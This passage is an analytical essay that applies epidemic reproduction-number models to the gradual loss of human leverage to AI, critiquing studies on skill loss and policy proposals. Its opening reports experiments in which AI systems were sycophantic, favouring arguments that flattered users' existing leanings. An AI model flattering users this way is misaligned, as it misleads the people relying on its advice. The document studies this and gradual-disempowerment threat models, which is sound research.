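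Experiments can measure an effect directly. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to share with someone else. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without AI, after chatting with an ordinary AI system, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic (more flattering and agreeable). The ordinary system was already sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument supported the user's leaning.

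Nevertheless, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after chatting with it, relative to people who didn't chat. The extra flattery weakened this effect, making the result statistically indistinguishable from not using AI. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI would push people further apart. An analyst who had only the transcripts would probably have made the same mistake and given the coupling the wrong sign.

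But people whose choices converge haven't necessarily kept their leverage. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary AI system improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the convergence came from good advice. On questions of taste or morality, convergence could mean that people considered more arguments, or that many of them adopted one system's view. The latter would be a cultural loss even if everyone was happy with their decisions.

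The two studies also seem to conflict on what users want. In *Who's in Charge?*, users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than average, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic system less useful and less enjoyable. Both findings could be right, because the risks are concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An average over 30 standard economic decisions may be a poor guide to what someone wants when she asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband.

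The choice of comparison group matters too. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), which Wang cites for the erosion of human ties, includes an experiment in which 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI system. Because everyone used AI, the experiment can test the effect of sycophancy but not the effect of AI use itself.

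### A feedback loop fitted to data

*The enrichment paradox*, by Park, Kim and Han, comes closest to a feedback loop fitted to data. In its model, people who delegate tasks to AI lose skill, and people with less skill delegate more. Skill is not leverage, but people need it to take work back, so it affects how long losses of leverage last. The equations are

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(C − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

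H is human skill, D is the share of tasks people delegate, and C is the capability of AI. All three run from 0 to 1, and C is not the relational capital in Wang's model. In the first equation, people learn at rate α from the tasks they still do and forget at rate β as they delegate. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them relearn slowly after losing all their skill. In the second equation, people delegate more when AI is better than they are (at rate γ) and when others delegate (at rate δ). β and δ don't stand for spread and repair here.

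When C is below one, the model has two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and another with no skill and complete delegation. Near full skill, people take up delegation at rate γC and give it up at rate γ, so C can be read as the reproduction number, with a threshold of one. Even below this threshold, a population that reaches the dependent state stays there. A linear calculation near full skill leaves out the feedback loop that sustains this state, because losing skill increases delegation only where people already delegate.

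In these equations, however, the trap exists no matter how bad the AI is. Even with C at zero, people who had lost all their skill would keep delegating everything to a system that can do nothing, because everybody else does. The model is therefore a poor guide to how easily people would abandon an AI system that didn't work.

Park, Kim and Han estimate the forgetting rate β in four domains.

| Domain | Evidence | Period | Forgetting rate, β |
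|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Students who had used GPT-4 scored 17% lower without it | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Medicine | Doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies fell by 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | Spatial memory fell by about 30% among GPS users | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Aviation | 38% of pilots failed basic awareness tasks | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

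Each rate is the one unknown adjusted to fit a single observation, so the equation would match any decline, as the paper acknowledges. The observations are also of different kinds. The students did worse than classmates who had no access to GPT-4, so they may have learned less without forgetting anything. The 30% in navigation is an interpretation of a correlation between GPS use and memory. In aviation, 38% of pilots failed, and the paper treats this as if the average pilot had lost 38% of their skill.

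The paper gives the ratio of the two rates as about 25, but this compares a rate per session with a rate per month. Per year, the doctors' rate is about 1.0 and the pilots' is about 0.024, a ratio of more than 40. An analyst who needed a forgetting rate for another profession, such as tax inspection, would have little basis for choosing between these rates.

### The PISA test scores

The paper's main test uses more data, the mathematics scores of 15-year-olds in 15 countries on the international PISA assessments between 2003 and 2022. Park, Kim and Han fit the first equation to 102 scores, using each country's internet adoption as a proxy for D. With three parameters, the equation explains 94.6% of the variation.

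This is less impressive than it sounds. Much of the variation is lasting differences between countries, so a forecast of no change in any country might also do well. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, which the count of three parameters doesn't appear to include. The paper ranks models by BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The equation's BIC is 521, compared with 541 for a straight line for each country and 547 for an exponential decline with a separate starting level for each country. Counting 15 starting scores would add about 69 to the equation's BIC and move it from first place to last.

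Internet adoption is a weak substitute for delegation, since a student who goes online may be practising mathematics there. The last of these tests also predates the release of ChatGPT. But the main limitation is that the fit doesn't test the loop. It takes D as given, so it tests whether delegation reduces skill but not whether lost skill leads to more delegation.

### The threshold near 0.85

According to *The enrichment paradox*, human skill collapses when AI capability (C) passes about 0.85. This number comes from a simulation of 100 people, in which final skill falls most steeply near that value. On average, people keep 59% of full skill when C is 0.85 and 16% when it is 0.90. In the paper's equations, however, full skill stays stable until C reaches one.

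Park, Kim and Han explain the difference by random fluctuations that push people into the trap early, but the starting point also matters. Everyone in the simulation begins with about 80% of full skill and delegates about 10% of tasks. With the paper's baseline rates and C at 0.9, the equations lead from that starting point to the trap even without randomness. Starting from 95% skill and 2% delegation, they lead back to full skill. The threshold stayed between about 0.82 and 0.92 when Park, Kim and Han varied five other parameters, but they didn't vary the starting point in this check. A threshold for AI capability means little unless one also knows how skilled people are and how much they already delegate. Park, Kim and Han call their threshold a "model-derived hypothesis".

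The evidence that AI has passed 0.85 is also dated. The paper divides AI scores by expert human scores on four tests, which cover general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023. The newest model compared, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, averaged 0.96 and reached at least nine-tenths of the expert human score on every test. Because the paper caps the ratio at one, these tests can hardly measure any later progress.

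Exam scores may also measure the wrong thing, since an exam covers only part of a doctor's work. GPT-4 reached the maximum score of 1.00 on the medical exam in 2023. If that were its true capability relative to doctors, the equations would imply that once doctors delegated any work to it, they would eventually delegate everything. Park, Kim and Han accept that such scores are upper bounds on capability.

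### Practice, failures and relearning

The paper's best-known numbers are also results of simulations. With C at 0.9, people end up with 13% of full skill if AI never fails and 35% if it is unavailable a quarter of the time. If a rule makes them do 20% of tasks without AI, they keep 31% instead of 16%, which is the source of the claim that such practice preserves 92% more capability. Reaching the paper's 50% threshold for resilience requires doing 40% of tasks without AI. Practice and failures both work by making people do the task themselves. But the model doesn't include any harm from failures, whereas a hospital whose system goes down may harm patients before its doctors benefit from the practice.

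Relearning matters as much as forgetting for an entry of K, because it helps determine how long a loss lasts. None of the four forgetting rates comes with a measured relearning rate, and the paper assumes one. It then argues that dependency is practically irreversible, and that people who had lost all their skill and then gave up AI completely would need about 2,000 time units to regain half of it.

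Solving the paper's equation gives a recovery time of about 92 units. The higher figure seems to come from applying the very slow initial pace to the whole recovery, although learning speeds up as skill returns. The paper's sensitivity analysis gives 78 units for the same value of ε. Losing half of one's skill under complete delegation takes about 23 units at the baseline forgetting rate, so recovery takes roughly four times as long. Recovery is slow but far from irreversible, and people in the model stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating.

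### How precise must the couplings be?

Even good measurements might not settle whether R0 is above one. In the three-domain example, the couplings between domains are 0.7, the self-couplings are 0.4 and R0 is 1.10. The table shows how errors in these numbers would affect R0.

| What researchers know only roughly | Range of R0 |
|---|---|
| All three couplings between domains, to within 20% | 0.96 to 1.24 |
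| One of those couplings, to within a factor of two | 0.96 to 1.28 |
| All lifetimes, to within 20% | 0.88 to 1.32 |

The 20% ranges assume that all the errors go in the same direction, but independent errors would partly cancel. With a standard error of 20% on each coupling between domains, the standard error of R0 is about 0.08, and a 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.94 to 1.26. To be sure that R0 is above one, researchers would have to know that no coupling between domains is more than 14% below its estimate. But the entry derived from oil varied by a factor of four under plausible changes to the assumptions.

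An error in the lifetimes matters more because it affects every entry, including the self-couplings. If losses last twice as long as researchers think, R0 is twice as high as they estimate. An upper limit from growth rates also has this problem, because it depends on the same lifetimes.

Researchers could also miss weak couplings. The three-domain example has three entries of zero. If each were really 0.05, few studies would detect them, and an analyst who set every statistically insignificant result to zero would leave them out. Yet together they would raise R0 by 0.05, enough to move a society from 0.96 to 1.01.

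## Which changes would bring the number below one?

If a vaccine makes a share p of the population immune, each infected person infects only R0(1 − p) others. That number is below one when p is greater than

1 − 1/R0

For measles, with an R0 between 12 and 18, this means immunising about 92% to 94% of people.

The same rule applies to any measure that weakens every coupling by the same percentage. In the three-domain example, where R0 is 1.10, every coupling, including each domain's effect on itself, would have to fall by just over 9%. Repairing every loss 10% faster would also be enough, because the average loss would then last about four and a half years instead of five.

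A society whose R0 is just below one is still in a poor position if outside pressure continues, because each loss from outside grows to many times its original size. Limiting the total to five times the original loss requires an R0 of 0.8, which means cutting every coupling by 27%.

### Cutting only some of the couplings

Few policies affect everything at once. *A new method for estimating the effort required* (Roberts and Heesterbeek, 2003) proposed a separate threshold for measures aimed at one type of host, such as vaccinating cattle but not wildlife. This threshold, now called the type reproduction number, is the number of new cases of one type that a case of the same type leads to, directly or through other types.

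One unit of economic loss in the example directly causes 0.4 units of further economic loss. It causes another 0.95 units through politics and culture, calculated in the same way as the circuit gain but without the economy's effect on itself. The type reproduction number for the economy is therefore 0.4 + 0.95, or 1.35. Using this number instead of R0 in the vaccination rule gives a required reduction of 26%. A government could reduce by 26% either everything that causes economic loss or everything that economic loss causes.

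Some measures are narrower still and affect only the contact between two types. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, introduced the target reproduction number for these. One splits K into C, which contains the couplings that a policy can change, and B, which contains the rest. The target reproduction number is then

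T = ρ(C(I − B)⁻¹)

where ρ stands for the spectral radius. The inverse equals I + B + B² + ..., so it adds up every route a loss can take through the untouched couplings before it meets a targeted one again. (This is the definition from a 2015 correction, because the original formula failed for some combinations of targets.) To reach the threshold, the targeted couplings must fall by 1 − 1/T.

| Couplings that the policy changes | Target number | Cut needed |
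|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.10 | 9% |
| The three between domains | 1.17 | 14% |
| Everything that economic loss causes | 1.35 | 26% |
| One coupling between domains | 1.59 | 37%, from 0.70 to 0.44 |
| The economy's effect on itself | 8.47 | 88%, from 0.40 to 0.05 |

Shuai and colleagues prove that when R0 is above one, targeting more couplings makes the required cut smaller. A policy that targets too few couplings may be unable to bring R0 down to one. For example, if the couplings between domains were 0.72 instead of 0.70, R0 would stay above one even if a policy eliminated the economy's effect on itself.

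Bats carry Nipah virus, which can also infect pigs and people. Reducing transmission among pigs cannot eliminate the virus while bats sustain it by themselves. Tuberculosis in British cattle and badgers may be easier to control. According to *Eliminating bovine tuberculosis in cattle and badgers*, if the type reproduction numbers of both species are above one but finite, neither can sustain the disease without the other. Sufficiently strong control in either species would then end it in both.

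Target numbers also help address the complaint by Li and colleagues that R0 depends on how an analyst divides the rates between new loss and repair. In the three-domain example, different divisions gave 1.10, 1.17 and 1.59, and all three values appear in the table. Lewis, Shuai and van den Driessche show in *A general theory for target reproduction numbers* that many rival reproduction numbers are target numbers for different kinds of control. So an analyst who gets 1.59 by counting only the economic losses that culture causes as new loss has calculated that this one coupling must fall by 37%, not that all the couplings must.

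When R0 is below one, the same calculation gives a safety margin. If the couplings between domains are 0.5 and R0 is 0.9, the target number for one coupling is 0.58. That coupling could grow by a factor of 1/0.58, from 0.5 to 0.86, before losses began to sustain themselves.

### Repairing losses faster

Doubling the decay rate of political loss halves everything that political loss causes, because each loss lasts half as long. In the three-domain example, this lowers R0 from 1.10 to about 0.90. Halving only the coupling from politics to culture lowers R0 less, to 0.96, because political losses still cause further political losses as before.

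The basic reproduction number would fall to exactly one if the political decay rate were multiplied by the type reproduction number, rising from 0.20 to 0.27 a year, so that political losses lasted 3.7 years instead of five. Shortening them to 4.3 years would be enough if a government also reduced the coupling from the economy to politics by 20%. Lewis and colleagues derive equations for such combinations, which can be used to find the cheapest.

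The measure with the smallest percentage cut may not be the easiest to carry out. *The effect of men who have sex with men (MSM)*, a model of sexually transmitted infections, makes this point about vaccination, where the cost depends on the size of the group. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour* therefore multiplies the required percentage by the group's share of the population. If a group with a type number of 4 makes up a tenth of the population, 75% of its members need immunity, or 7.5% of everyone. A group with a type number of 1.5 that makes up 60% of the population needs only 33% coverage, but that is 20% of everyone. For leverage, the percentages would be weighted by each measure's political difficulty and economic cost, which are harder to count than doses of vaccine.

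### The strongest link may be the wrong one to cut

The effect of a small change in one coupling on R0 is

∂R0/∂Kᵢⱼ = uᵢvⱼ / (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃)

Here v is the right eigenvector, which gives the mix of losses across domains that the system settles into, and u is the left eigenvector, which measures how much damage a loss in each domain does in the long run. Reducing the coupling from j to i therefore helps most when losses in j are common and losses in i are especially harmful.

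Take the earlier example in which a cultural loss does twice as much damage as the others. The formula gives these results.

| Coupling | Strength | Fall in R0 per unit of reduction | Strength at which R0 is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture to politics | 1.40 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Politics to economy | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Economy to culture | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Cutting the weakest coupling by 0.05 lowers the reproduction number four times as much as cutting the strongest by 0.05. In percentage terms, though, the three couplings are equally good targets, since any one of them would have to fall by 37% to bring the number down to one. Percentages are the safer comparison because they don't depend on the units in which an analyst measures losses.

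Even when couplings are measured in percentages, a strong one can be a poor target if little of the loss it causes feeds back to where it started. *Dynamics and control of infections on social networks of population types* found this with HIV in the Vietnamese province of Can Tho. Transmission per person was highest from female sex workers to their male clients, and most infections occurred in the clients' female partners. Yet the best way to reduce infections in the whole network was to interrupt transmission to and from people who injected drugs. By analogy, a government could pick the wrong target by choosing either the most harmful influence or the domain with the most losses.

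The formula is reliable only for small changes. In the original three-domain example, every coupling has a sensitivity of one third, so the formula predicts that removing one of the 0.7 couplings would lower R0 from 1.10 to 0.87. R0 actually falls to 0.40 because the removal breaks the circuit. *Dynamical importance and network perturbations* (2024) warns about the same problem in networks, where removing a link changes an entry of the adjacency matrix from one to zero.

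### Removing links and members from a network

With many institutions, the equivalent goal is to lower the network's largest eigenvalue, λ₁. *Characterizing the dynamical importance of network nodes and links* defines the importance of a link or member as the percentage by which removing it lowers λ₁. In the hub network, where λ₁ is 10, removing the hub reduces λ₁ to zero, but cutting off one of the 100 agencies reduces it only to 9.95. The sensitivity formula predicts 9.90. This error is in the opposite direction to the one in the three-domain example, so a modeller can't correct for it with a fixed rule.

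Finding the group of k members whose removal together lowers λ₁ most is much harder. *Network connectivity under a probabilistic node failure model* (2020) reports that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find the best group quickly in every large network. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten institutions out of a thousand, too many to check one by one. The survey *Analysis and Control of Epidemics* (2015) reports that choosing which links to remove is also NP-hard, and that it is difficult to predict how far a given shortcut will fall short of the best solution.

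There are still faster ways to choose what to remove. To pick k members from a network with n members and m links, the NetShield algorithm takes a number of steps roughly proportional to nk² + m. For ten removals from a thousand institutions with 5,000 links, that is about 105,000. *Approximation Algorithms for Reducing the Spectral Radius to Control Epidemic Spread* (2015) describes two simpler rules, one based on the leading eigenvector and the other on each member's number of links. Neither came with a guarantee of how close its result would be to the best possible, and the paper develops methods that do. *Approximating Spectral Impact of Structural Perturbations in Large Networks* (2010) extends the sensitivity estimate to whole sets of links that are removed, added or changed in strength. The survey also mentions efficient methods for some problems where a planner spreads resources over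 a network instead of deleting parts of it.

Nobody has a map of the links, which is probably a bigger obstacle for leverage than computing time. Removing a court or a ministry is also rarely practical. The hub network suggests less drastic options. Its R0 is 2 when β/δ is 0.2, and any of these changes would bring R0 to one or slightly below.

- The supplier stops serving 76 of its 100 agencies.
- Every link becomes half as strong.
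- The links from the supplier to the agencies become 75% weaker, or the return links do.
- People repair losses at the supplier in 15 months instead of five years.
- Five separate suppliers replace it and serve 20 agencies each, which gives an R0 of 0.89.

The return links could be the most practical target, since agencies that kept enough caseworkers could still threaten to leave.

Having five suppliers would lower R0 less if they influenced one another. If each affected the other four as strongly as it affects an agency, R0 would be 1.38. Breaking up a monopoly is therefore of limited use when the new companies copy one another's products and lobby together.

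### What would actual proposals change?

Kulveit and colleagues group their proposals into measuring disempowerment, limiting AI's influence, strengthening people's influence, and researching how to keep a whole civilisation of humans and AI systems serving human interests. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The table sorts some of their proposals, and a few others, by the quantity in the model that each would mainly change.

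| Proposal | What it would mainly change | Evidence that it protects leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tax AI revenue and redistribute it | Outside pressure | None, and oil states suggest a harmful side effect |
| Require human participation in important decisions | Outside pressure | Screenwriters won limits on AI in 2023, but the lasting effect is unknown |
| Limit corporate political spending | Coupling from the economy to politics | Plausible, but nobody has measured the coupling |
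| Make democratic processes faster and more representative | Decay rate of political loss | Plausible |
| Require AI output that people can understand | Decay rate in several domains | Plausible |
| Preserve human skill through regular practice | Decay rate in several domains | Simulations only |
| Use several AI suppliers instead of one | Shape of the network | Follows from the model, but nobody has tested it |

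The sorting is approximate because most of these policies would change more than one quantity.

### Reducing the outside pressure

A tax that makes AI labour more expensive gives firms less reason to replace workers, but it doesn't change R0 unless it also changes what happens after workers lose their jobs. Below the threshold, the tax can still be very useful. At an R0 of 0.9, halving the outside pressure halves the lasting loss, as much as lowering R0 to 0.8 would. Above the threshold, it only delays the loss. With an R0 of 1.1 and losses that last ten years, halving the pressure means a society would take 37 years to lose what it would otherwise lose in 20.

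How the government spends the money also matters. Kulveit and colleagues suggest redistributing it and subsidising human participation in key sectors. Payments to citizens may weaken citizens' influence over the state, as in the earlier example of shifted burdens. Subsidised work could preserve some of that influence, but only if the work is needed, because a government loses little by ending a subsidy for jobs that AI systems could do just as well.

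A legal minimum of human participation prevents some losses directly. On the five-member appeals panel described earlier, a rule reserving three seats for humans would let them decide cases without any AI system's agreement if all three voted together. The rule would achieve less if the human members only had time to approve an AI system's recommendation.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits of this kind to serve mostly as stopgaps, for two reasons. First, limits sacrifice some of the value AI could provide, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to evade them. For example, a company could have a human sign every decision but still leave the decisions to AI. Second, limits work badly unless many countries adopt them, because the countries that refuse may end up with the strongest economies and the least powerful citizens.

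That assessment seems right for a society with an R0 above one, but it is too pessimistic for a society with an R0 below one. If a limit holds for 30 years in such a society and the pressure has eased by the end, the society permanently avoids much of the loss that would have built up in that time.

### Weakening a coupling

Limits on corporate political spending are the most direct way to weaken the coupling from the economy to politics. In the three-domain example, this coupling has to fall by 37%, but spending is only part of it. If spending accounts for half of the coupling and the rest stays the same, the effect of spending has to fall by 74%. If it accounts for a third, even a complete ban would leave R0 above one.

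Companies could also spend the money elsewhere. Suppose a limit lowers the coupling from the economy to politics from 0.70 to 0.44, but companies buy media outlets instead, which creates a coupling of 0.26 from the economy to culture. One unit of loss in any domain still causes 1.1 units in total, so R0 remains exactly 1.10.

*A model for mosquito-borne epidemic outbreaks with information-dependent protective behaviour* finds that when mosquitoes have no other animals to bite, protection that only some people adopt always raises R0, because the bites fall on fewer people. A spending limit with gaps could have a similar effect if it moved money to the channels where money buys the most influence.

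US law is also an obstacle. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not restrict corporations' independent political spending. Legislators would therefore have to rely on disclosure rules, public funding of campaigns or a constitutional amendment. Opponents would argue that restricting political speech is itself a loss of political leverage.

### Helping people win leverage back

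Several proposals by Kulveit and colleagues would work mainly by speeding up repair. If AI systems had to produce legislation and scientific results that people can follow, people could notice a loss sooner and would find it easier to take the work back. Forecasting tools such as conditional prediction markets, which estimate what would happen if a government adopted a given policy, could provide earlier warning. Better tools for collective bargaining could help people respond.

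"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with other AI systems. They might restore people's leverage faster than people could alone. But if the same few companies supplied everyone's delegates, the delegates would add another hub to the network.

Faster and more representative democracy would presumably shorten political losses. Kulveit and colleagues doubt, however, that direct democracy would satisfy citizens better in the long run, because it would leave the state more exposed to harmful changes in culture. In the three-domain example, reforms that double the political decay rate lower R0 to 0.90. If they also create a coupling from culture to politics, R0 rises again, but it stays below one until that coupling reaches 0.55. The added exposure would therefore keep R0 from falling below one only if culture's new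 influence on politics were nearly as strong as the existing couplings.

Preserving skill has a more certain drawback, since people who practise without AI work more slowly or less accurately in the meantime. The strongest figures in its favour still come from the simulations in *The enrichment paradox*. A less disruptive first step would be to check, as RAND recommends, whether an organisation could restore human decision-making at all. Skilled staff also don't guarantee repair, because an agency's director may prefer the software even if its caseworkers could do the job.

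### Prevention can need less than recovery

The 1 − 1/R0 rule assumes that losses are still small. Once a society is in a trap, it needs a larger cut because the losses help sustain the spread.

In the small model with a trap, the trap disappears only when R0 falls below 0.75. If R0 is 1.1, a 9% cut in the spread rate is enough while almost all leverage is intact. Once the loss has reached the trap, the cut has to be 32%, unless people can win back a large amount of leverage at once. In Wang's example of reliance on AI, a small amount of use already dies out without intervention, but removing the trap would take a cut of about a fifth in the basic rate at which users recruit others.

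Safan, Heesterbeek and Dietz (2006), in *The minimum effort required to eradicate infections in models with backward bifurcation*, calculated the effort needed for a disease that people catch more easily the second time. If a recovered person is r times as susceptible as someone who has never had the disease, the bifurcation is backward when

r > 1 + μ/α

where μ is the death rate and α the recovery rate. Applied to workers' bargaining power, μ would be the rate at which people retire and new workers replace them. If careers last 40 years on average and losses last five, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.025/0.2, or 1.125. Eliminating established losses would then take more than the usual rule implies if workers who had regained their bargaining power were over 12.5% easier to deprive of it again. That might happen if employers rehired them on temporary contracts.

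The drawback of early action is that a government has to choose it before anyone can be sure that R0 is above one. If R0 is actually 0.94, losses would have faded without help once the outside pressure eased. A 9% cut in all couplings would still have some value, because it would reduce the total loss that follows from each unit of outside loss from about 17 units to seven.
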